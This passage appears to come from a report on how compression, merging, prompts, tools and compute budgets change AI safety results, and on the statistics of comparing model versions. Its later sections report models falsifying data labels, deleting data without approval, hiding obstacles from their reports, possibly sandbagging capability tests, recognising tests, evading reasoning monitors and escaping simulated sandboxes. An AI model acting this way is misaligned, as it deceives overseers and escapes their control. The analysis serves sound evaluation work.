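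Testers can also try prompts similar to the likely triggers. In the misalignment experiment, an instruction that resembled the one used in training produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model and 15.7% for the exact instruction. A tester who knows roughly what the training prompts looked like has some chance of exposing a fault that appears only with certain prompts. The original developer has that information, but a customer who downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't.

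## Can a model become less safe without further training?

The changes in the last two sections all involved more training. A developer can also change a finished model without training it, either by doing simple arithmetic on its weights or by changing only the software around it. These changes take little effort, so a model may go through several of them between its safety tests and its deployment.

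### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, 16 in a 4-bit copy. Suppose a small group of weights ranges from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are 0.05 apart, so rounding turns a weight of 0.137 into 0.15 and a weight of −0.021 into 0. If a unit in the network adds these two weights, its result rises from 0.116 to 0.15. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.003 apart, and the largest rounding error falls from 0.025 to about 0.0015.

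*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested quantised copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. In another, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. The table gives the percentage-point change in compliance at 4 bits.

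| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. The 4-bit Llama also refused more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at judging harm. At 8 bits, no model's compliance changed significantly. The verdict still flipped on 3% to 10% of the prompts in the first test, in both directions, so one changed answer is weak evidence that a copy's overall compliance has changed.

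Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Random errors as large as the real ones raised compliance in some copies and lowered it in others, with an average change close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real rounding errors, the estimated change also reversed, though neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original. Errors half the real size cut Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points but hardly affected how well it predicted ordinary text. The effect therefore depends on the specific errors in each file, so no single value of *d* applies to all 4-bit quantisation.

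Some copies lose far more. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantised copies of six models with up to 7 billion weights. Eleven of the copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. In seven of those eleven, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of answer quality held steady or rose. The table shows four of the seven.

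| Model and method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all of these. By contrast, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points for copies in Q4_K_M, a popular format for personal computers that uses about 5 bits per weight, and in three finer formats. Kaya also found no significant change with Q4_K_M.

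The two studies got different results for Llama 3.2 3B, however. Its AWQ copy lost over a fifth of its refusals in Kadadekar's tests, but in Kaya's it complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and a different AWQ file, and either difference could explain the gap. A customer who knows only the model's name and the compression method can't tell which result to expect.

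Quantising a model can also make it more willing to deceive while barely changing its score on a truthfulness test. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantised Qwen3-4B in three ways. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, stayed between 50% and 52%. When the model had to write its own answers, the 4-bit copy complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, compared with 42.7% for the original. Compliance with other harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with 300 prompts a difference that small could be chance.

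Quantizing the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits raised its rate of harmful compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of repetitive, incoherent answers also rose, from 3% to 42%, so the change in the safety score probably reflects a loss of general ability as well as a loss of caution.

The models in these experiments are small. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods, which is mildly reassuring for commercial models. A deliberate attack is a separate problem. Kaya cites demonstrations that an attacker can prepare weights that seem harmless until someone quantises them. Tests on the full-precision original would not reveal that fault, but tests on the quantised copy might.

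### Pruning and merging

Pruning sets some weights to zero, which can make a model smaller or faster. A common method called Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.3 with an input strength of 1 scores 0.3, while a weight of 0.1 with an input strength of 10 scores 1. Wanda would remove the 0.3 weight first, even though that weight is three times as large as the other.

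Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, used the Wanda pruning method to remove half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes were right 90% of the time on the original model and 78% on the pruned one. Accuracy fell less with lighter pruning. The probes test the model's internal signals, not its answers, but some safety filters use such signals, so pruning could weaken those filters even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

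Whether a pruned model still refuses harmful requests depends on which weights the developer removes. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), researchers pruned three models with 7 to 14 billion weights by 30%. Protecting the parts of the network involved in safe behaviour led to refusal rates up to 50% higher than a similar method without that protection. Pruning can also increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights that contribute to unsafe answers, which raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

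Merging combines the weights of related models, as the K2 team did with its five specialists. Task arithmetic can add a specialist's skill to the original model by adding a fraction *λ* of the difference between their weights to the original's weights. If a weight is 0.40 in the original and 0.46 in a maths specialist, *λ* = 0.5 gives 0.43.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merged models from three originals and sent each one 400 harmful requests. The original Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 20% and 17% of the requests. Merging in a maths skill didn't raise these rates; they appeared to fall, but mostly because of how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Merging in an "uncensored" model, altered to remove its refusals, raised the rates to as much as 61% and 54%. Mistral 7B, which started at 48%, gave more harmful answers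 after either kind of merge.

These fixed requests made the merged models look about equally safe, but harder tests showed a large difference. On a sample of 50 requests, Qwen and Llama with the same maths skill gave harmful answers 10% and 6% of the time. When Ma and colleagues ran an automated search for wording that would defeat each model, the rates rose to 28% and 12%. Under a set of known jailbreak templates, Qwen's maths merges failed 66% to 76% of the time and Llama's 22% to 24%. The original Qwen was also much easier to break than the original Llama under the automated search, so the merge didn't create Qwen's weakness.

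Some engineers merge an assistant's weights with those of its base model to make its stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that this lowered the safety scores of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a test of toxic text, until they levelled off near the base models' scores. The merge changed this propensity but barely affected the models' capability on a test of hazardous knowledge, where Qwen's scores stayed between 60% and 62%.

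Merging two models that each pass their own test can also produce a model that lacks one of the tested properties. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes two versions of Gemma 3 1B, one trained to recognise harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. Four merging methods preserved the refusals but largely destroyed the ability to classify prompts. The refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the classification training, so its changes dominated the merged weights.

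### Instructions, tools and long sessions

A model can behave differently under a new system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, even if its weights stay the same. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on its chat service, claude.ai, and planned to address the problem in training for later releases. A company using either model with its own system prompt would not automatically get the correction.

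A new tool can make an old mistake more harmful. If the bank's assistant can only look up balances, a caller who deceives it learns a customer's balance. If the bank later lets it make transfers, the caller can empty the account, even though the assistant is no easier to deceive.

Longer sessions give an agent more chances to overcome obstacles and to cause harm, as the early versions of Mythos Preview did. But the effect of persistence on capability varies. In ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Anthropic prompted Mythos 5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Its average score rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16.

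Results also depend on the user. In Anthropic's chemistry trials, the model was more useful to people with more expertise. A trial with novices can therefore understate how much the same weights would help a specialist.

### More computation for each task

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or calls a tool, and evaluators usually limit how many it may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied these limits in *More compute, more capability*. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. One recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

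Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. One of AISI's simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 2.5 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could finish with a higher limit.

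AISI knew that models could do more than they showed within its limit of 2.5 million tokens. It kept the limit because without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to estimate a time horizon, and because using the same limit for every model made them comparable. When AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for simulated network attacks, the model's performance was still improving when it reached that higher limit.

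*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits between 5 million and 100 million. Newer models usually scored higher with the larger limits, so a low limit can underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's. The limit also affects forecasts. AISI found that the growth in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper when it used the higher limit.

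In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. Extra tokens can then only add successes, so the score at one token limit is a lower bound on the score at any higher limit. These rules are realistic for some attacks, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but less realistic for tasks where nobody can check the answer.

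The lower bound measured under a token limit is sometimes close to the model's full ability. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger limit hardly helped one model on Cybench, a set of security challenges, although that model had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. A model that hits its limit therefore wouldn't necessarily have done better with more tokens, and testers have to raise the limit to find out.

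Extra computation belongs in *e*, the earlier safety buffer formula's allowance for better prompting and tools. A developer who measured a 2-hour horizon and left room for it to double would have allowed for 4 hours, far short of 14. AISI expects larger budgets to become more accessible as tokens get cheaper, so the margin can also shrink after release.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released one set of weights as two products in June 2026. It offered Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners and Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to distil the model, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development.

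The cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

The filters greatly limit what the public can do with these weights. In a test that started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because it expected the filters to consistently route such work to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 would perform about as well as the older model.

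The evidence for this is good but limited. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Those runs involved only 41 different software flaws, so they provide less evidence than 410 independent tests would. The benchmark measures skill at writing exploits rather than evading filters. After separate tests in which people tried to defeat the safeguards, Anthropic concluded that doing so was extremely difficult but not impossible.

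The two products share a system card, but not every result in it applies equally to both.

| Subject | Version tested | Relevance to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity skill | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Applies if someone defeats the filters or steals the weights |
| Help with known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Applies under the same conditions |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files | Mythos 5 | Applies, according to Anthropic |
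| General ability | Both products | Similar scores unless a filter triggers |
| Alignment | Mainly Mythos 5 | Applies in part, because Opus 4.8 writes some of the answers |

The biological results also depend on how similar two checkpoints are. Anthropic didn't directly compare the helpful-only snapshot with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. AISI's cybersecurity results in the card also come from early checkpoints.

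On June 11, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it because the filter for frontier AI development had changed. The new filter sends flagged requests to an Opus model. Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier filter. The list of revisions includes no change to the weights.

### What a certificate must name

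A certificate for the bank's assistant should identify the exact file of weights the bank runs, including the compression method and the software that applied it. A checksum can confirm that the file is the right one, but it can't detect a new system prompt, an extra tool or a disabled filter. The certificate therefore has to list the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the active filters separately. If another model answers when a filter blocks a request, the certificate should also name that model.

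For an agent, the certificate should also list the limits on tokens, retries and session length. A claim that the agent can't complete a certain attack should include the largest budget at which testers saw the agent fail, and the operator should enforce a limit no higher than that. Otherwise, a customer could exceed the tested conditions by letting the agent run longer.

Suppose the software company tested its release candidate at 16 bits, with its own system prompt and an output filter. If a bank runs a 4-bit copy with a different prompt and no filter, it has changed three of the certified conditions before training the model on any transcripts.

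## How can a new version be compared with one already tested?

The bank can test its altered copy on the software company's messages and compare the results with the original's. It then has to decide whether any difference reflects a real change in the model and whether the test measures the same thing in both versions.

### When a difference is more than chance

Suppose the old version fails 10 of 5,000 tests and the new one fails 18, an 80% rise. If both versions had the same true failure rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. Statisticians call this figure the p-value, and by convention they call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 5%. The results are compatible with a true failure rate for the new version anywhere from 17% lower than the old one's to almost four times as high.

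When failures are rare, the difference between two failure counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum, which here is √28, or 5.3. The observed difference of 8 is about 1.5 times that, short of the 1.96 times needed for statistical significance. The comparison depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of tests, so safe models are hard to compare because they produce few failures.

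The table shows how many tests a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real increase.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Tests of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

Comparing two versions can take far more tests than certifying one. For a single version, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 0.1%. A comparison takes fewer tests if the developer already knows the old version's failure rate almost exactly, perhaps from long use. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% then takes about 9,900 tests of the new version.

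A developer who runs 40 different safety tests on two equally safe versions should expect about two statistically significant differences by chance at the 5% level. It can retest those two on fresh prompts before drawing a conclusion. It also should not assume that a non-significant decline is harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect a real one.

### Sending both versions the same prompts

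Some prompts are harder than others, which adds noise if each version gets a different set. When both versions get the same 5,000 prompts, the developer can look only at those where the results differ. If the versions are equally safe, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other.

If the old version fails on 10 prompts and the new version fails on 18, the conclusion depends on how many of those failures they share. If they share 9, the old version fails alone on 1 prompt and the new version fails alone on 9. A fair coin would split 10 tosses at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. If they share only 2, the split is 8 to 16. A fair coin would split 24 tosses at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the evidence that the new version is worse is weaker.

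Pairing helps less when a model's answers are partly random, because the same version can give different answers to the same prompt. Verdicts for Kaya's quantised copies changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, often without a significant change overall. A developer can send each prompt several times and compare the average results. Pairing also doesn't make the prompts more representative of real use.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 tasks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tasks came from employees' past use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step, then had each model produce that step again, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, for actions such as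 deleting cloud data without approval.

Even ignoring the pairing, that difference is too large to blame on chance, and the results suggest a reduction of between 30% and 69%. Although the total fell, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. However, OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

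### Showing that a new version is no worse

Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that the new one is as safe. With 50 tests of each version, even a large deterioration would usually go unnoticed. Drug researchers face the same problem when testing whether a cheaper treatment works about as well as an established one. They use a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and they judge the new treatment acceptable only if the results rule out a greater loss.

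In the example with 5,000 unpaired tests of each version, the earlier version failed 10 and the new one failed 18, so the new version's failure rate is 0.16 percentage points higher. The 95% upper confidence bound on the increase is about 0.33 points. The new version would therefore fail the comparison with a margin of 0.1 points and pass with a margin of 0.5. But a margin of 0.5 points would allow the failure rate to rise from 0.2% to 0.7%, and few banks would consider that "no worse". If both versions really fail 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 12,400 tests of each for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.1 points. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of tests needed.

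The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it can always find one that the new version meets. It also has to compare every update with the same reference version. If each of ten updates may be 0.1 points worse than the one before, the tenth may be a full point worse than the version testers examined. Drug researchers call this gradual decline biocreep.

### Counting old evidence towards a new version

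These methods don't use anything known about a new version before its tests begin. That seems wasteful after a small update to a well-tested model. With Bayesian statistics, the developer can use the old results to form a prior, a distribution that expresses what it believes about the new version's failure rate, and then update the prior with the new results.

One simple method is to count each old test as a fraction of a new one. If the company gives its 3,000 clean tests of the old version a weight of one half, they count as 1,500. Adding 1,500 clean tests of the new version then supports about the same bound as 3,000 clean tests of the new version alone. A weight of 0 discards the old evidence, and at a weight of 1 the old tests count fully, as if the update had changed nothing.

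Running fewer tests on the new version makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, but a 22% chance of passing 1,500. If the update caused the failures, the old tests can't detect them. The weight given to the old tests is therefore a judgement about the update, and the formula provides no way to make it.

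Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao are among the researchers who have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious approach for safety-critical systems. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, because few people could defend a complete prior in detail. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with those beliefs. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), by Strigini, Zhao and two colleagues, applies this method to replacements by combining the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement.

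Suppose the software company's old release has passed 30,000 tests without a failure. If the company had no strong opinion about the failure rate beforehand, it can now be 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%. Suppose it is also 90% sure that a small update has not raised the rate. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% chances of being wrong don't overlap and add up to 15%, so the company can be at least 85% sure that the new version's failure rate, *q*, is at most 0.01%.

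The company wants to be 95% sure of a weaker claim, that *q* is at most 0.1%. Let *θ* be the 85%, *a* the stricter rate of 0.01%, *b* the target of 0.1% and *m* the number of clean tests of the new version. The least favourable prior puts a probability of *θ* on a rate of exactly *a*, and the rest on a rate just above *b*. After *m* clean tests,

P(*q* ≤ *b*) ≥ *θ*(1 − *a*)ᵐ / [*θ*(1 − *a*)ᵐ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ᵐ]

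This reaches 95% after about 1,340 tests, fewer than half the usual 3,000. If *a* and *b* were equal, tests without failures would not raise the probability, because in the worst case an acceptable version and an unacceptable one would have almost the same failure rate.

The result depends mostly on the 90%.

| Confidence that the update did not raise the failure rate | Clean tests of the new version |
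|---|---|
| 99% | about 210 |
| 90% | about 1,340 |
| 70% | about 2,580 |
| 50% | about 3,490 |

In the last row, the company would need more tests for the Bayesian calculation than for the ordinary confidence bound. The Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this version is good, and someone who starts with serious doubts needs more evidence to bring that probability to 95%. The ordinary bound instead limits how often a bad version would pass.

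The company could try to justify 90% with a track record of eight harmless updates in a row. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for repeated successes, that record would support a 90% chance that the ninth is harmless, provided the updates are alike. But the company would first have to establish that the eight were harmless, which takes thousands of tests for each update. A customer such as the bank is in a worse position because it could not base its 90% on a different model's results. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same coding data, one model's refusal rate fell by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3.

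### Estimating two rare failure rates from one batch

A developer with access to both versions can use the difference between them to estimate how often each one fails. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that safety fine-tuning had made too rare to count without a lot of sampling. Their method exaggerates the difference between the two models until the failure becomes common, measures the failure rate at that point, and extrapolates back to estimate the rate in each model.

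In the main example, the open model Qwen3-8B completes one line of a program that compares two secret tokens, such as passwords. The secure answer takes the same time whatever the tokens contain. A plain comparison counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts by each model usually produce no failures. Directly measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand attempts.

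At each step of an answer, the original model gives every possible next token a probability *p_M*, and the fine-tuned model gives it *p_N*. The first part of the method builds a family of artificial models with probabilities proportional to

*p_M* × (*p_M*/*p_N*)^*α*

Setting *α* to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Positive values go past the original, away from the fine-tuned model. Suppose the insecure choice depends on one token, which has a probability of 1% in the original model and 0.1% after fine-tuning. Each increase of 1 in *α* multiplies the odds of that token by about ten, so its probability is about 9% at *α* = 1 and 51% at *α* = 2.

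Next, the researchers had to choose a value of *α*. As *α* increased, the logarithm of the failure rate rose in a roughly straight line, then levelled off as failures became very common. They wanted a value that produced plenty of failures but was still on the straight part. To find it without labelling which answers were failures at many values of *α*, they measured how far each artificial model's outputs had moved from the original's. In the example, this gave *α* = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

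A line needs a slope as well as a point. For each failing answer, the two models' probabilities show how quickly that answer becomes more likely as *α* grows. The average over the failing answers estimates the slope *s* of the log failure rate. If *P* is the failure rate at the chosen point *α*\*, the estimate at any other point *β* is

*P* × e^(*s*(*β* − *α*\*))

With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the 12% failure rate at 4.5 implies a rate of about 1 in 7,000 for the original model and 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned one.

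Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Each batch used about 1,000 labelled answers, plus unlabelled ones for choosing *α*, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The largest errors were on longer pieces of code. One estimate was about five times too high, and another was only 12% of the true rate. Underestimates like the second are more dangerous for a safety claim.

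They also tried reweighting the failures, as Kim and colleagues did with maths problems. The reweighted estimate was accurate when the exaggerated model failed in the same ways as the real one. When it failed in different ways, the estimate could be about 1% of the true rate, because the batch contained none of the failures that mattered. An auditor would need a direct count to know which case applied, and the method is meant to avoid that count.

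A comparison of two versions depends entirely on the slope, *s*. The estimates for the original and the fine-tuned model lie on the same line, one unit apart, so their ratio is always e^*s*. A slope measured at 4.5 therefore has to hold between −1 and 0. The method also gives no extrapolated estimate unless the slope is positive, so it can measure how much a fine-tune reduced a failure but can't detect an increase. A tester has to reverse the direction to study a harmful fine-tune.

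All of this evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code, with fixed prompts. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which the software company has but a bank using the model through an interface usually doesn't. Within those limits, it makes practical some comparisons that would otherwise need hundreds of thousands of labelled answers.

### When the measuring instrument changes

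A large, significant difference between versions can still come from the test rather than the models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 checkpoints and sent them 440 unsafe requests.

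Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned with the same data and settings complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. Someone comparing two training recipes using one copy of each could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the recipes. Repeated tests of the same model file also gave different scores, which varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

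If the bank repeats its fine-tuning next month, the new file needs its own tests, even with the same transcripts and settings, because the seed can change the resulting model. The seed doesn't undermine a certificate for one particular file, since the bank runs only that file.

The number of compliant answers also doesn't measure how harmful those answers are. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning on one of the datasets made Mistral 7B's compliant answers more toxic on average, and some became extremely toxic. Llama complied with more requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

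Fine-tuning can also produce answers that the judge was not built to assess. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some of the training data contained only multiple-choice or yes-or-no answers. After training on science quizzes, one Qwen model often answered unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, which made the model seem less safe when it had actually become less capable.

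The conclusions also changed with the benchmark and the judge. On models fine-tuned on general instructions, Llama Guard's ratings of harm did not match another judge's ratings of compliance. Harmfulness also depended on when training stopped. It generally rose during the first two passes through the data, then often fell, and for the two larger models it ended near its starting level. A developer who stopped early and one who continued could therefore report opposite results from the same data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings that make the model best at its intended task, since that is the version people would use.

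A simple precaution is to read a sample of answers from both versions, including those the judge scored as safe. If the new version's answers have become much shorter or no longer make sense, the developer has to fix the scoring before comparing rates.

Developers also change their tests between releases. OpenAI says scores from its earlier system cards should generally not be compared with those in its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Developers can solve this by running the old version again on the new test, as OpenAI did for several models. OpenAI also corrected its published health scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding a misconfiguration in the test, though the model had not changed.

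Rerunning the old version doesn't remove every bias. OpenAI built some of its harder tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and some of its jailbreak tests from attacks designed to defeat earlier models. Suppose two versions each fail on 2% of requests, but on different ones. On a test made from the old version's failures, the old version will fail every time and the new one almost never, even though neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that its jailbreak prompts put the older models at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to search for new failures in both versions, with the same tools and effort.

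### When the new version recognises more of the tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can distort a comparison even when the prompts and the judge stay the same. Suppose two versions each fail 1% of the time in real use but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 10% of the tests and the new one recognises 50%, their measured failure rates are 0.9% and 0.5%. The new version appears 44% safer, and running more of the same tests makes this false difference more statistically significant.

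OpenAI's coding simulation provides a partial check on whether Astra improved on Sol because it recognised the test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is good evidence that openly expressed awareness didn't cause the improvement, but a model can also recognise a test without writing it down.

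Apollo Research found much more awareness in its own tests, where Astra expressed it in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But according to OpenAI, Apollo believes that low rates like Astra's provide little evidence either way, given this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

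A model may also behave worse in a test if it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real consequences. When AISI tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity work, the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks it carried out. In earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. Since models can make this mistake, harmful behaviour in even an obvious simulation is a warning that a model could do the same to real systems.

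These problems make the next release hard to interpret. OpenAI first developed GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less prone to what the company calls laziness. But ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI decided that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done, so it held the model back. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

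GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes several differences. The new version was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also declined in places, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. The new version was also more capable, scoring 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

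Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, because if awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour in tests, equal scores with more awareness imply worse behaviour in use. But the published results don't establish how much this awareness influenced GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour, and the effect could be small. The decline in jailbreak resistance is easier to interpret, because awareness would tend to hide such a weakness and so is unlikely to explain it.

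Capability tests have the opposite problem, since a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model deliberately did badly when it recognised a test. But the two groups used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement.

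### When failures become harder to see

The number of failures a monitor reports depends on how often the model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. If two versions misbehave equally often, but the monitor catches 80% of the cases in one and 40% in the other, the second will appear twice as safe.

Training can lower the share of a model's shortcuts that a monitor catches. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40% of its tasks and mentions three quarters of them in its reasoning. The developer then trains it with a penalty for shortcuts that, by mistake, also applies to what it writes in its reasoning. The model might learn only to mention shortcuts less often, still taking them in 40% of tasks but mentioning just a quarter of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then find shortcuts in 10% of tasks instead of 30%, and the developer would see a large improvement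 even though the model takes shortcuts as often as before.

The same concern applies to the 34 and 73 severe flags in OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for severe misbehaviour would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which are often visible without the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle deception, because a deliberate error can look like an honest mistake.

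Monitorability is AISI's term for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many properties that support monitorability are weakening in new models, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published with the report in December, describes models that can solve harder problems without visible reasoning than earlier models could, and can better control what their reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

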